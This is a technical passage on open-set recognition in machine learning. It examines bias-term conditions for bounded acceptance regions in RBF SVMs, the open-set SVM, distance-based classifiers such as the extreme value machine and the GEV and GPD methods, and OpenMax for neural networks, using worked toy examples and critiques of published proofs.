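The PI-SVM does better than the W-SVM on all four datasets when there are no unknown classes. In the most open tests, each method leads on two datasets, and the only large difference is on faces. But the PI-SVM's score falls more than the W-SVM's on every dataset as unknown classes are added, by 12.8 points against 9.9 on letters and 6.8 against 2.6 on faces. The results are consistent with the W-SVM's gate and exclusion curve lowering accuracy somewhat on known classes and helping to reject unknown ones, although the tests do not isolate either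 part. The last column mostly supports the original complaint about one-class models, with the objects as an exception.

The PI-SVM lacks both the W-SVM's gate and its guarantee. Mendes Júnior and colleagues, who include one of the PI-SVM's inventors, report that the 2014 work did not prove that the positive region is bounded. They add that the region can be unbounded, depending on where the SVM's bias term falls relative to the scores in the Weibull fit. In their tests on about twenty datasets, the PI-SVM still performed nearly as well as a new SVM they designed to guarantee a bounded region.

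## When a support vector machine has a bounded positive region

Whether the PI-SVM has a bounded positive region depends largely on the bias term b of its underlying SVM. Mendes Júnior and colleagues proved that any SVM with an RBF kernel has a bounded positive region if and only if b is negative. They posted the result in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2022.

### Why the sign of the bias term matters

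The score of an RBF SVM is

s(x) = Σ yᵢαᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) + b.

Here αᵢ is the weight on training example i, yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and a larger γ makes the kernel narrower. As x moves away from all the support vectors, every kernel value tends to 0 and the score tends to b.

The published proof uses this limit directly. A version with explicit distances also bounds how far the region can extend. Let A be the total weight on the positive examples, which in a standard SVM equals the total weight on the negative ones. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest support vector.

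- If b is negative, the positive examples add at most A·exp(−γd²) to the score, and the negative examples only subtract from it. The SVM can accept x only if A·exp(−γd²) is larger than |b|, so every accepted point lies within √(ln(A/|b|)/γ) of a support vector.
- If b is positive, the negative examples subtract at most A·exp(−γd²). Beyond the same distance this is less than b, so the SVM accepts every point.

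An RBF SVM with a positive bias therefore accepts nearly all of a very large ball, about twice as much as a linear SVM.

In a one-vs-rest system that rejects an input when every SVM scores it below zero, every known class has a bounded region if every SVM has a negative bias. With only two known classes, the SVMs can't both have a negative bias, because the SVM for cod against salmon is the SVM for salmon against cod with the signs reversed. If one has a bias of −0.2, the other has a bias of 0.2.

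The proof works for any kernel that depends only on distance and tends to 0 as the distance grows. Mendes Júnior and colleagues list the generalized T-Student, rational quadratic and inverse multiquadric kernels as other examples. The proof doesn't work for linear or polynomial kernels, whose values can grow without limit.

### When the bias is exactly zero

The proof covers negative and positive values of b but leaves out b = 0, where the region may be bounded or unbounded. Mendes Júnior and colleagues recognise this when they discuss SVMs trained without a bias term. Far from the data, the score of such an SVM approaches 0 from above or below, depending on the training examples.

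With a Gaussian kernel, the support vector furthest out in a given direction outweighs the others at points far enough away in that direction. Suppose an SVM without a bias term is trained to recognize salmon from one salmon at 1 and two trout at 0 and 2. The outermost example on each side is a trout, so the SVM rejects all distant inputs and its positive region is bounded. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore not strictly true when the bias is zero.

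The dogs and frogs give the opposite result. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees about (2, 2) swaps each dog with a frog, so an RBF SVM trained on these six points has a bias of exactly 0. Each dog is closer to (100, 100) than its matching frog is, so the score there is positive and the SVM still labels the point a dog. With γ = 1, this score is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. A computer rounds it to zero, so the label depends on how the software treats zero.

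### What the theorem means for the PI-SVM

The PI-SVM uses a Weibull curve to convert each SVM score to a probability of inclusion, and rejects the input if the largest probability is below a threshold δ. Far from the data, the score for each class tends to b, so the probability tends to P_I(b), the value of that class's curve at b. This value is 0 if b is below the curve's location parameter. If all priors are set to 1, the region for a class is unbounded when its P_I(b) is above δ and no other known class has a higher value. If P_I(b) is below δ for every class, the PI-SVM rejects all sufficiently distant inputs.

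Take the two curves that Jain and colleagues' method gave for salmon and cod in the earlier example. Suppose that both SVMs have a bias of 0.4 and that δ is 0.1:

- For salmon, P_I(0.4) = 1 − exp(−(0.4/0.98)^3.6) = 0.04. This is below the threshold, so the salmon region is bounded.
- For cod, P_I(0.4) is 0.36, as before. This is above the threshold, so the PI-SVM labels every sufficiently distant input a cod, whatever its direction.

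Raising δ to 0.4 would bound the cod region too. Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe the danger of an unbounded region more loosely, as a bias within the range of scores used to fit the Weibull curve. The salmon bias of 0.4 is within its fitted range of 0.3 to 1.2, yet the salmon region is bounded. Comparing P_I(b) with δ determines exactly whether a region is bounded.

The example also shows that the PI-SVM can have a bounded region when its underlying SVMs do not. Both SVMs have a positive bias, so each would accept all distant inputs on its own, but the Weibull curve and threshold together raise the required score above zero. If the curve's location is 0 or more, every negative bias gives a probability of 0, so the PI-SVM is bounded whenever all its SVMs have negative biases. It can also be bounded when some of the biases are not negative.

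### A bounded region can still be large

The distance limit from the proof gives an idea of how large a bounded region can be. With b = −0.01, a total positive weight of 10 and γ = 0.1, it is

√(ln(10/0.01)/0.1) = √69.1 ≈ 8.3.

The region may therefore extend up to about 8.3 units from the support vectors. If the training data lie in a square with sides of length 1, that is almost six times the square's diagonal. The limit depends much more on the width of the kernel than on the size of the bias:

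| Bias b, with A = 10 | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 48 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| −0.01 | 83 | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| −0.000001 | 127 | 12.7 | 1.27 |

Dividing the bias by 10,000 increases the limit by only about half, while dividing γ by 100 makes the limit ten times as large. Kernels that fall more slowly allow much larger regions. With A = 10, b = −0.01 and the kernel constants set to 1, the limit is 2.6 units for a Gaussian kernel, 32 for a rational quadratic kernel and 1,000 for an inverse multiquadric kernel.

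These are upper limits, and nearby negative examples can keep the region much smaller. But in some common set-ups the limit is too large to exclude any input. If a designer scales d features to run from 0 to 1, as Cruz and colleagues did with their network data, no two inputs are more than √d apart. LIBSVM sets γ to 1/d by default, so with the same weights and bias the limit is 2.6√d. An SVM could then accept every possible input and still satisfy the theorem.

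### The open-set SVM

Mendes Júnior and colleagues used the theorem to design an SVM that favours a negative bias during training. They called it the specialized SVM in early versions of the paper and the open-set SVM in the journal version. The journal version's raw results and code are available through *Supplementary Material for "Open-Set Support Vector Machines"* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2022).

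The method adds one term to the standard objective and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + λb.

The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of its side of the margin, and C sets the penalty for falling short. In this formula, λ is the weight on the new term, not the Weibull scale. A positive λ makes the optimization favor a lower bias.

SVM software usually solves an equivalent problem in terms of the weights αᵢ, called the dual. The objective of the dual stays the same, but one constraint changes. A standard SVM requires Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so the positive and negative examples have equal total weight. Setting the derivative of the new objective with respect to b to zero gives

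Σ αᵢyᵢ = λ,

so the positive examples now have λ more weight than the negative ones. The extra weight raises the kernel sum near the positive examples, and a lower b offsets it there. Far from the data the extra weight has no effect, and only the lower b remains.

One dog at (3, 3) and one frog at (1, 1) are enough to show this. With γ = 0.1 and C = 10, training gives these results:

| λ | Weight on dog | Weight on frog | Bias b | Distance accepted beyond the dog, directly away from the frog |
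|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 1.77 | −0.07 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.32 | −0.72 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 0.82 | −1.45 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | −8 | 1.1 |

The dog scores exactly 1 and the frog scores −1 or less in every row, so the designer needs data other than the training data to choose λ. A high λ leaves only a small region in which new dogs are accepted, and by λ = 9 the frog has no weight.

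The weight λ also has an upper limit. Lowering b by 1 increases the slack of each positive example by at most 1, which adds at most C·m₊ to the objective, where m₊ is the number of positive examples. If λ is larger than C·m₊, the reduction from the λ term exceeds this increase, so reducing b lowers the objective without limit. At λ = C·m₊, every positive example must have weight C and every negative example weight 0, which leaves nothing to optimise. Mendes Júnior and colleagues therefore search for λ between 0 and this limit.

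When C is at least 1, some λ in the allowed range provably gives a negative bias. The proof assumes extreme kernel values, such as negative examples that coincide with a positive one, so a much smaller λ is usually enough for real data, and often λ = 0 works.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues don't prove that their procedure for choosing λ will find a suitable value. They use a grid search, which trains models with many parameter settings on part of the training data and tests them on the rest. The search gives any model with a non-negative bias an accuracy of minus infinity, so it never selects one. But the final SVM trains on all the training data, and its bias could be positive even though the bias in the search was negative. In that case, the designer has to increase λ and train again. They never needed to do this in their experiments. The missing proof is a minor inconvenience, because anyone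 can read the bias b from the trained model.

The optimisation problem stays convex, and a standard SVM training algorithm can solve it with a different starting point. Classifying an input requires one SVM score per known class and doesn't use Weibull curves or one-class SVMs.

### Which methods guarantee a bounded region

In their 2019 revision, Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared the open-set SVM with eight other classifiers, four of which also guarantee that the regions of all known classes are bounded:

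| Method | Bounded region guaranteed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-vs-rest SVM, RBF kernel | No | b may be positive |
| Decision boundary carving | No | Moves the SVM's boundary but doesn't force b below zero |
| 1-vs-set machine | No | A slab is unbounded |
| PI-SVM | No | P_I(b) may exceed the threshold |
| One-class SVM for each class | Yes | The RBF kernel sum falls below a positive offset |
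| Support vector data description for each class | Yes | Encloses the class in a ball in the RBF kernel's implicit space |
| W-SVM | Yes | One-class gate |
| Extreme value machine | Yes | Class scores fall with distance from the training data |
| Open-set SVM | Yes | Training and selection require b to be negative |

Decision boundary carving is an earlier method for matching photographs to the cameras that took them. It trains an RBF SVM and then shifts the decision boundary, usually towards the positive class, by the amount that minimises training error. This shift can make a positive bias negative, but the method doesn't check whether it does.

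### The comparative experiment

The experiment used 22 datasets, from a yeast dataset with 9 classes to a collection of object photographs with 1,000. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained on 3, 6, 9 and 12 known classes and used the remaining classes of each dataset as unknowns. Nine of the datasets have more than 12 classes, so only those had unknown classes left when 12 were known. For each setting they drew the known classes at random ten times and gave every method the same training and test examples. They tuned all the methods by open-set grid search.

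The CIFAR10 photograph and MNIST digit datasets were less open than they appear, because the neural networks that produced their features had trained on all ten classes, including those later used as unknowns. For ImageNet, Mendes Júnior and colleagues avoided this by using 360 classes that the network had not been trained on.

They used six measures. Normalized accuracy is the average of the accuracy on known classes and the accuracy on unknown ones. Harmonic normalized accuracy uses the harmonic mean of the same two numbers:

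2 / (1/accuracy on known + 1/accuracy on unknown).

A classifier that is 90% accurate on known classes and 30% accurate on unknown ones scores 60% on the first measure and 45% on the second. One that rejects everything scores 50% on the first and 0% on the second. The other four measures were F-measures, two designed for open-set tests and two for ordinary classification.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues combined the results by comparing the methods' average ranks. They used the Bonferroni–Dunn test, which compares one chosen method with each of the others, at the 95% level. The open-set SVM ranked first on most of the six measures, with the PI-SVM and the extreme value machine close behind. Ranks measure how consistently one method beats another but not by how much, so a method could rank first with very small gains.

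The PI-SVM came close to the open-set SVM without guaranteeing a bounded positive region, which is surprising if such a region is essential. The one-class SVM and the W-SVM do guarantee one, but neither was among the two closest competitors.

### Most one-vs-rest SVMs already have a negative bias

The signs of the biases help explain this result. Averaged over the 22 datasets, 98.5% of the binary SVMs in the ordinary one-vs-rest system had a negative bias. The lowest share was 93%, on the yeast data, and four datasets reached 100%. The PI-SVM builds on SVMs of the same kind, so its regions were probably bounded in nearly every test, although the method does not guarantee this.

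Mendes Júnior and colleagues offer an informal explanation. In one-vs-rest training, the negative examples outnumber the positive ones and come from several classes, so they tend to surround the positive class. In their toy dataset, two compact classes lie inside a third, ring-shaped class. The SVMs for the inner classes have negative biases, while the SVM for the ring has a positive bias because no negative examples lie outside the ring.

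Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, derive a limit in which the numbers of examples alone are enough. If the kernel is so narrow that different training examples have a kernel value of practically 0, each example affects only its own score. Let there be n₊ positive examples with weight α₊ each and n₋ negative examples with weight α₋ each. If C is large enough, every example lies exactly on the margin, so

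α₊ + b = 1, −α₋ + b = −1 and n₊α₊ = n₋α₋.

Solving these equations gives

b = (n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋).

With 12 equally large known classes, each one-vs-rest SVM has 11 negative examples for every positive one, and b is −0.83. With three classes b is −0.33, and with two it is 0. The arrangement of the classes does not affect b in this limit, but at wider kernels it also matters, as the ring shows. A negative bias in this limit does not indicate a good classifier either, because the SVM accepts only a tiny region around each positive training example.

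Mendes Júnior and colleagues also counted the signs of the biases in one-vs-one systems, which train a separate SVM for each pair of known classes, and found that 50.3% were negative on average. About half should be negative, because the choice of positive class is arbitrary and swapping the two labels reverses the sign of b. One of the two regions is always unbounded, so a one-vs-one system can't get a bounded region for every class from the biases alone. It would have to reject distant inputs when it combines the results of the pairs. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that this sometimes happens, but they could not guarantee it.

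### How much the proof is worth in practice

If 98.5% of ordinary one-vs-rest SVMs already have bounded regions, bounding the remaining 1.5% can't explain much of a consistent advantage over them. The extra parameter λ is a more likely source, because it can tighten a region that is already bounded, and the grid search chose it by testing on withheld classes. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A comparison with an SVM that had its threshold tuned the same way, but no condition on the bias, would have helped.

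The exceptions still matter because a one-vs-rest system accepts all distant inputs if even one of its SVMs has a positive bias. If each of 12 SVMs independently had a 1.5% chance of a non-negative bias, about one system in six would contain at least one such SVM. The real share could be quite different, since the exceptions may be concentrated in systems with few known classes.

Average scores on these datasets would barely reflect such a failure, because the unknown inputs came from the same datasets as the known ones and few are likely to lie far from all the training data. A broken sensor could produce inputs that far away. A system with one positive bias might perform well in every test and still give all of those inputs the same known label.

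A designer can ensure that the positive region is bounded without using the open-set SVM. The theorem applies to any trained SVM with an RBF kernel, so the designer only needs to check that b is negative for every known class. (LIBSVM stores the bias with the opposite sign, so its stored value must be positive.) For a PI-SVM, the designer calculates P_I(b) for each class and compares it with δ. Either check takes one short calculation per class, and a model that passes has the same guarantee as an open-set SVM. The designer should also calculate the distance limit, because an SVM with a bias of −0.000001 passes the check but may still have a large positive region.

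## Bounded classifiers built from distances

The bias term b matters because an SVM score approaches b far from the training data. Several classifiers published since 2015 avoid this problem by using scores that depend only on distances to the training data. The earliest is based on a theorem by Bendale and Boult about sums of such scores.

### Sums of abating functions

An abating function stays under a limit that falls with distance from the training examples. Bendale and Boult prove that when several compact abating probability (CAP) models are summed with non-negative weights, a threshold can still bring the open-space risk down to any desired level, including zero.

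To show that the positive region is bounded, let the weights add up to C, and suppose the classifier accepts x when the weighted sum is at least τ. If every model gave x a score below τ/C, the sum would be below τ. So at least one model must give x a score of τ/C or higher, and by the earlier threshold theorem, every such point lies within a fixed distance of a training example. The positive region therefore fits inside a finite union of bounded regions, so it is bounded. The printed proof uses the smallest of the models' separate zero-risk thresholds where it needs the largest, but this does not affect the result. The same argument works for the maximum of several models. A constant such as an SVM's bias term does not fall with distance, so the theorem does not cover a score that includes one.

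### Thresholded density estimates

The theorem also covers a much older tool. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each of n training examples and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(‖x − xᵢ‖).

If the bump K is a Gaussian, p is a non-negative sum of abating functions, so a classifier that accepts x only when p(x) exceeds a positive threshold has a bounded positive region. When ν = 1, each of the ℓ weights in a one-class SVM is at most 1/ℓ, and the weights must sum to 1, so they are all equal. The SVM's score is then a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. The two training salmon in the W-SVM example had equal weights, so a density estimate with a suitable threshold accepts the same intervals.

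*Open-set recognition for different classifiers* (Mendes Júnior, 2018) takes another density estimate, based on nearest neighbours, from a standard textbook. If V is the volume of the smallest ball around x that contains k of the m training examples, the estimated density at x is k/(mV). With k = 3 and the six dogs and frogs as training examples, the estimate is 0.16 at the dog at (3, 3). At (100, 100), the ball must have a radius of 137 to contain three examples, so the estimate is 0.0000085 and any reasonable threshold rejects the point.

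If the designer uses the same ball to estimate the posterior probability of a class, the volume V cancels, and the distant point is again classified as a dog with certainty.

Density estimates can be slow to compute. Rudd and colleagues used image features with 4,096 dimensions to test a classifier that updates kernel density estimates as new data arrive. After 24 hours it had processed fewer than 40 training examples, and they calculated that full training would take about 18 years.

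### The nearest non-outlier method

Bendale and Boult wanted a classifier for what they call open-world recognition, in which the system rejects unknown inputs, people label them, and the system adds the new classes. A W-SVM would need retraining with each addition, but the nearest class mean classifier needs only the average of the new class's feature vectors, because it labels each input with the class whose mean is closest. Before measuring distances, it applies a matrix W, learned from an initial set of classes, that moves members of the same class closer together and usually reduces the number of dimensions.

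This classifier never rejects anything. It can output probabilities, but it computes them with a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1 over the known classes:

P(class i | x) = exp(−½dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−½dⱼ).

If dᵢ is the squared distance to the mean of class i, the probability of "dog" at (100, 100) differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²²⁶. The point is extremely far from both means but slightly closer to the dog mean.

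The nearest non-outlier method replaces the softmax with a score that falls in a straight line from the class mean:

fᵢ(x) = c · (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖/τ).

Here μᵢ is the mean of class i, and c is one divided by the volume of a ball of radius τ. Since c is the same for every class, it doesn't affect the decision. The rule finds the nearest class mean and rejects the input if that mean is τ or more away. Without a transformation and with τ = 2, all three dogs are less than 2 units from their mean at (3.33, 3.33), and (100, 100) is 137 units away.

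*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) changes the softmax in another way, by applying it to 1/distance. Far from every mean, the inverse distances tend to 0, so the probability of each of the n known classes tends to 1/n. Any threshold above 1/n would give a bounded region, but the method instead checks how well these values agree with a neural network's class probabilities.

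Bendale and Boult tested their method on ImageNet's 2010 competition data, which has 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. They learned W on 50 or 200 categories, added more to reach a total of 200 or 500, and tested with 100 to 500 unknown categories. Learning W took 15 to 22 hours, while adding a category took only as long as computing a mean. They chose τ by withholding some of the initial categories, and changing it by 20% made little difference.

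With 500 known and 500 unknown categories, the method's accuracy was almost 74% higher than the ordinary nearest class mean classifier's. Much of this gain comes from being able to reject unknown images. In a smaller but more informative test, Bendale and Boult also put a threshold on the softmax probabilities, which did about as badly as no rejection. When all test categories were known, the new method performed comparably to the original, so it lost little by being able to reject.

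### What a projection does to the bound

The nearest non-outlier method accepts a ball around each class mean in the space that W produces, not in the original feature space. Bendale and Boult prove in a second theorem that if the open-space risk after a linear map from n dimensions to m is at most δ, the risk in the original space is less than εδ for some ε.

This is true if T is invertible. T may stretch or rotate the space, but both T and its inverse map bounded regions to bounded regions. The claim can fail if T discards a direction.

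Suppose T keeps only the first coordinate of the dogs and frogs. The dogs are then at 3, 4 and 3, their mean is 3.33, and a radius of 1 accepts everything from 2.33 to 4.33. In the original plane, this interval corresponds to a vertical strip of unlimited length. The strip contains the point (3, 1,000,000), which T maps to the same value as the dog at (3, 3). In general, a bounded region in the projection corresponds to an unbounded cylinder in the original space. The slab of the 1-vs-set machine is the simplest case, where the bounded region is an interval of scores along a single direction.

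The theorem doesn't formally contradict this, because of how Bendale and Boult word it:

- They measure risk inside a large ball of fixed radius, which cuts off the cylinder. For a positive δ, the conclusion is then empty, because the risk ratio never exceeds 1 and any ε above 1/δ will do.
- For zero risk, the condition is almost impossible to meet. They define open space in the projection as the image of the original open space. The point (3, 900) is in open space and lands on 3, exactly where two of the dogs land. Every part of the accepted interval is therefore open space as well, and its risk is 1. Only a classifier that accepts practically nothing could have zero risk.

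A designer would more naturally measure the projection's open space from the projected training examples. With balls of radius 1 around them, the interval from 2.33 to 4.33 has zero risk. But in the original space, the strip covers about 4,000 square units inside a disc of radius 1,000, and the small discs around the three dogs cover at most 9.4 of them, so the risk is above 0.997.

Bendale and Boult warn that a non-zero risk may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions. The warning should also cover zero risk in this second sense. Their method has a bounded positive region in the projected space, but bounding it in the original space requires a separate limit, such as one on the untransformed distance to the class mean.

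### The ratio of two distances

A single radius for every class is a crude rule, because some classes are more spread out than others. Mendes Júnior adds that raw distances are unreliable in high dimensions, and reports that even a separate distance threshold for each class did not generalise well. The open-set nearest-neighbour classifier, from 2017, uses a ratio of distances instead. It finds the training example x₁ closest to the input x, then the closest example x₂ that belongs to a different class, and computes

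R = d(x, x₁)/d(x, x₂).

The classifier assigns the input to the class of x₁ if R is at most a threshold T between 0 and 1, and rejects it otherwise. The ratio R always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the number of dimensions, which makes it easier to search for a good threshold. The search withholds some of the training classes.

Far from all the data, the two distances become nearly equal and R tends to 1. The triangle inequality shows how far the region can extend. If x₁ and x₂ are L apart, then d(x, x₂) is at most d(x, x₁) + L, so an accepted input must satisfy

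d(x, x₁) ≤ T·L/(1 − T).

With T = 0.8 the limit is 4L, and with T = 0.99 it is 99L. The dogs and frogs give these results for T = 0.8:

| Input | Distance to nearest dog | Distance to nearest frog | Ratio R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5) | 0.71 | 3.54 | 0.20 | dog |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | unknown |
| (10, 10) | 9.22 | 12.73 | 0.72 | dog |
| (100, 100) | 136.5 | 140.0 | 0.975 | unknown |
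| (1,000, 1,000) | 1,409.3 | 1,412.8 | 0.997 | unknown |

The classifier rejects (2, 2) for ambiguity, because the point lies halfway between the classes, whereas it rejects the last two points for distance. Mendes Júnior tolerates the rejections between known classes in exchange for a bounded region. The same threshold, T, controls both kinds of rejection, so the designer cannot adjust them separately. Raising T to accept more inputs between the dogs and frogs also extends the accepted region outwards.

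Mendes Júnior tested how much the bound matters by comparing the classifier with a variant that accepts an input if its two nearest training examples, drawn from any class, have the same label. This variant also rejects doubtful inputs between classes, but at (100, 100) both neighbours are dogs, so its region is unbounded. Plots of the regions on a two-dimensional dataset with three classes show the difference clearly. In the 2017 experiments on large public datasets, the ratio classifier significantly outperformed the competing methods.

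Geng and Chen object that the threshold is still set empirically, without information about the unknown classes, and that a decision based on two training examples is vulnerable to outliers. For example, a single training dog mislabelled as a frog would make the classifier reject some new dogs and call others frogs.

### The extreme value machine

The extreme value machine of Rudd and colleagues also uses distances to other classes, but it does so during training and gives each training example its own radius.

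1. For each training example xᵢ, find the closest examples from other classes and halve their distances. Each half-distance estimates how far the class could extend from xᵢ before it meets a neighbour.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution to these half-distances, which gives a scale λᵢ and a shape κᵢ. Extreme value theory is the justification for using this curve.
3. Score a new input x by the estimated probability that it lies inside the margin of xᵢ, which is exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).
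4. Take the highest score among the examples of each class, and choose the class with the highest result. Reject the input if that result is below a threshold δ.

For the dog at (3, 3), the half-distances to the three frogs are 1.41, 1.80 and 1.80. A maximum-likelihood fit gives a shape of about 13 and a scale of 1.75. The score is therefore close to 1 near the dog and drops steeply around 1.75 units away. With δ = 0.1, the classifier accepts every point within 1.87 units of this dog.

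The region accepted around example i is a ball of radius λᵢ(ln(1/δ))^(1/κᵢ), and the positive region of a class is the union of these balls. This union is bounded as long as the threshold δ is above zero. Setting δ to half the openness breaks this condition when a test has no unknown classes, because δ is then zero and the machine accepts every input.

Storing a curve for every training example would take a lot of memory, so the machine discards redundant examples. An example is redundant if another example of its class covers it, meaning gives it a score of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest set that covers the whole class is a set cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for large classes. Rudd and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly keeps the example that covers the most uncovered ones. For the first 50 ImageNet classes, it kept 16,309 of 64,817 examples. Discarding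 examples can't weaken the bound, because it only removes balls from the union.

On the letters benchmark, the extreme value machine's F-measure was slightly lower than the W-SVM's, but the machine stored about a tenth as many vectors relative to the size of the training set. Rudd and colleagues then compared it with the nearest non-outlier method on ImageNet. They started with 50 known classes, added 50 at a time up to 200, and tested with up to 200 unknown classes. The extreme value machine had far better accuracy and F-measure at every stage.

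Two details of the ImageNet test weaken the link between this result and the theory. The best number of half-distances per curve was 33,998, about half the training set, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of extreme values. The machine also performed poorly with Euclidean distance, so Rudd and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Multiplying an input by 1,000 leaves all its cosine similarities unchanged, so a ball in this measure is an unbounded cone in the feature space. The version that did well on ImageNet therefore has a bounded region only if the designer first scales every input to the same length.

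### When the known classes are a poor guide

The extreme value machine uses the distance to other known classes to set how far a class extends. Suppose the three frogs move 18 units left and 18 down. The radius around the dog at (3, 3) grows from 1.87 to about 14.6, and the machine now accepts an input at (10, 10) that it previously rejected, although neither the dogs nor the input has moved. The ratio classifier has the same weakness because its distance limit is proportional to L. Its ratio for (10, 10) falls from 0.72 to 0.24.

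Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, consider the machine's reliance on the arrangement of the known classes its most important drawback. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* also notes this reliance. Vignotto and Engelke built a simple counterexample with 600 training points from three two-dimensional normal distributions, one of them far from the other two. The 800 test points included a fourth, unknown class, which was clearly separate from the others but closer to the isolated class than the other known classes were. The machine's AUROC was 0.853. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, so a better choice of δ would not have improved it.

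They also object to the Weibull fit itself because it assumes that half-distances can be arbitrarily close to zero, which is false when two classes are fully separated.

To solve this, they ignore the class labels when deciding whether an input is known. They propose two classifiers, named after the distributions they use.

The GEV (generalised extreme value) classifier finds the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour and fits a Weibull distribution to these distances. It rejects a new input whose nearest-neighbour distance would be improbably large for a known point. The designer chooses the probability threshold, say 5%, which is roughly the share of known inputs that the classifier will reject. In the example with the frogs moved away, every training point still has a neighbour one unit away, while (10, 10) is 9.2 units from the nearest dog, so its distance is still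 unusually large.

The GPD classifier (for generalised Pareto distribution) looks at how the distances from the input to its nearest training points grow. Let D₁ to Dₖ be the k smallest distances and Dₖ₊₁ the next one. The classifier computes

ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(Dᵢ/Dₖ₊₁).

Inside a cloud of data in p dimensions, the number of training points within a small distance grows as the distance to the power p, and ξ tends to −1/p as the training set grows. Outside the cloud, all the nearest points are about equally far away, so ξ tends to 0. For the input (100, 100) and k = 2, the three smallest distances are 136.5, 136.5 and 137.2, and ξ is −0.005, compared with the −0.5 expected inside two-dimensional data. A second test rejects inputs that pass this one if the training data around them are too sparse.

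On the counterexample, the GPD classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 and the GEV classifier 0.999. Both produce boundaries that follow the shape of the training data, much like those of a thresholded density estimate.

In this experiment, all three classifiers have bounded positive regions at any useful threshold. The extreme value machine fails because its boundary is at the wrong distance, and the threshold theorem is no help in choosing the right distance.

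The other tests gave less dramatic results. On the letters benchmark, the GPD classifier did best, the GEV classifier and the extreme value machine were competitive, and all three beat a one-class SVM. Unknown letters probably lie about as far from known letters as those do from each other, so the extreme value machine's assumption is reasonable there. Vignotto and Engelke go further and argue that known classes convey no information about unknown ones, so tuning on withheld classes can mislead. That warning is fair for a deployed system but too strong for benchmarks that draw their known and unknown classes from the same collection.

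Vignotto and Engelke also trained on healthy patients from a thyroid dataset and treated 250 sick patients as unknown. The extreme value machine cannot run on this problem because it needs at least two known classes. The GPD classifier had an AUROC of 0.931, the one-class SVM 0.912 and the GEV classifier 0.897. The first two figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the settings that gave the best results. None of Vignotto and Engelke's tests used more than 21 features, far fewer than the 4,096 in the ImageNet experiment.

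### An open-set random forest

A random forest classifies an input by a vote among decision trees. Each tree splits the feature space by comparing single features with thresholds, and the outermost regions extend to infinity. Forests work well on tabular data such as financial records, so Feng, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, looked for a way to make them reject unknown inputs.

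A tree-based distance can treat two inputs as distant if they rarely end up in the same leaf. Feng and colleagues point out that this fails far from the data because all points in an unbounded leaf can have exactly the same proximities to the training examples, so the distance stops growing.

They use the proximities to learn an ordinary distance instead. A Gaussian process, a flexible regression method, estimates how strongly a difference in each feature separates two inputs in the forest. They multiply the features by the resulting weights and apply an extension of the ratio classifier that compares groups of K neighbours rather than single ones. In their tests on synthetic data, standard benchmarks and investment funds, the method outperformed the leading distance-based classifiers.

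Feng and colleagues cite Bendale and Boult's theorem on transformed features to justify working with the weighted features. This justification holds as long as every weight is nonzero, because the transformation is then invertible. But the regression is designed to give irrelevant features very small weights. A weight of 0.001 makes the accepted region 1,000 times as long in that feature's direction as a weight of 1 would, and a weight of zero turns the region into an unbounded cylinder. A feature that doesn't help separate the known classes may be the only one that distinguishes an unknown class from them.

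## The guarantee in features learned by neural networks

The bounds described so far hold in whatever feature space the classifier receives. In older systems a person designed that space, but a neural network learns it. The network passes an image's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts all the weights together. The last layer gives one raw score per known class, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. A designer can still bound the region of accepted features, but this does much less to limit which images the classifier accepts.

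### The OpenMax theorem

Softmax probabilities do not bound open-space risk, because raising the largest score always raises the probability of its class. Researchers had also generated "fooling images", which networks assign to a class with near certainty although no person would. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) replaced softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which uses the activation vector, the list of raw scores for all the known classes.

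1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances between those vectors and their mean.
3. For a new image, use the fitted curve to estimate the probability that its activation vector lies too far from the class mean. Reduce the score of the class in proportion, and add the amount removed to an extra score for "unknown".
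4. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The theorem is that thresholding the probability of "unknown" manages open-space risk "as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for activation vector. The short proof relies on the Weibull probability in step 3, which rises with distance from the class mean, so its complement falls and can serve as a compact abating probability. Bendale and Boult's two earlier theorems, on sums of such models and on transformed spaces, are supposed to extend the result to OpenMax's final output.

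The argument works for a simpler rule that Bendale and Boult also describe, which rejects an image whenever the Weibull probability exceeds a limit. With Euclidean distance, the accepted activation vectors then lie in a ball around the class mean. The argument is weaker for the full OpenMax calculation. The printed formula has the Weibull term the wrong way round, so it penalises images close to the mean, although the intended meaning is clear from the text. Even with the formula corrected, the proof does not account for negative scores.

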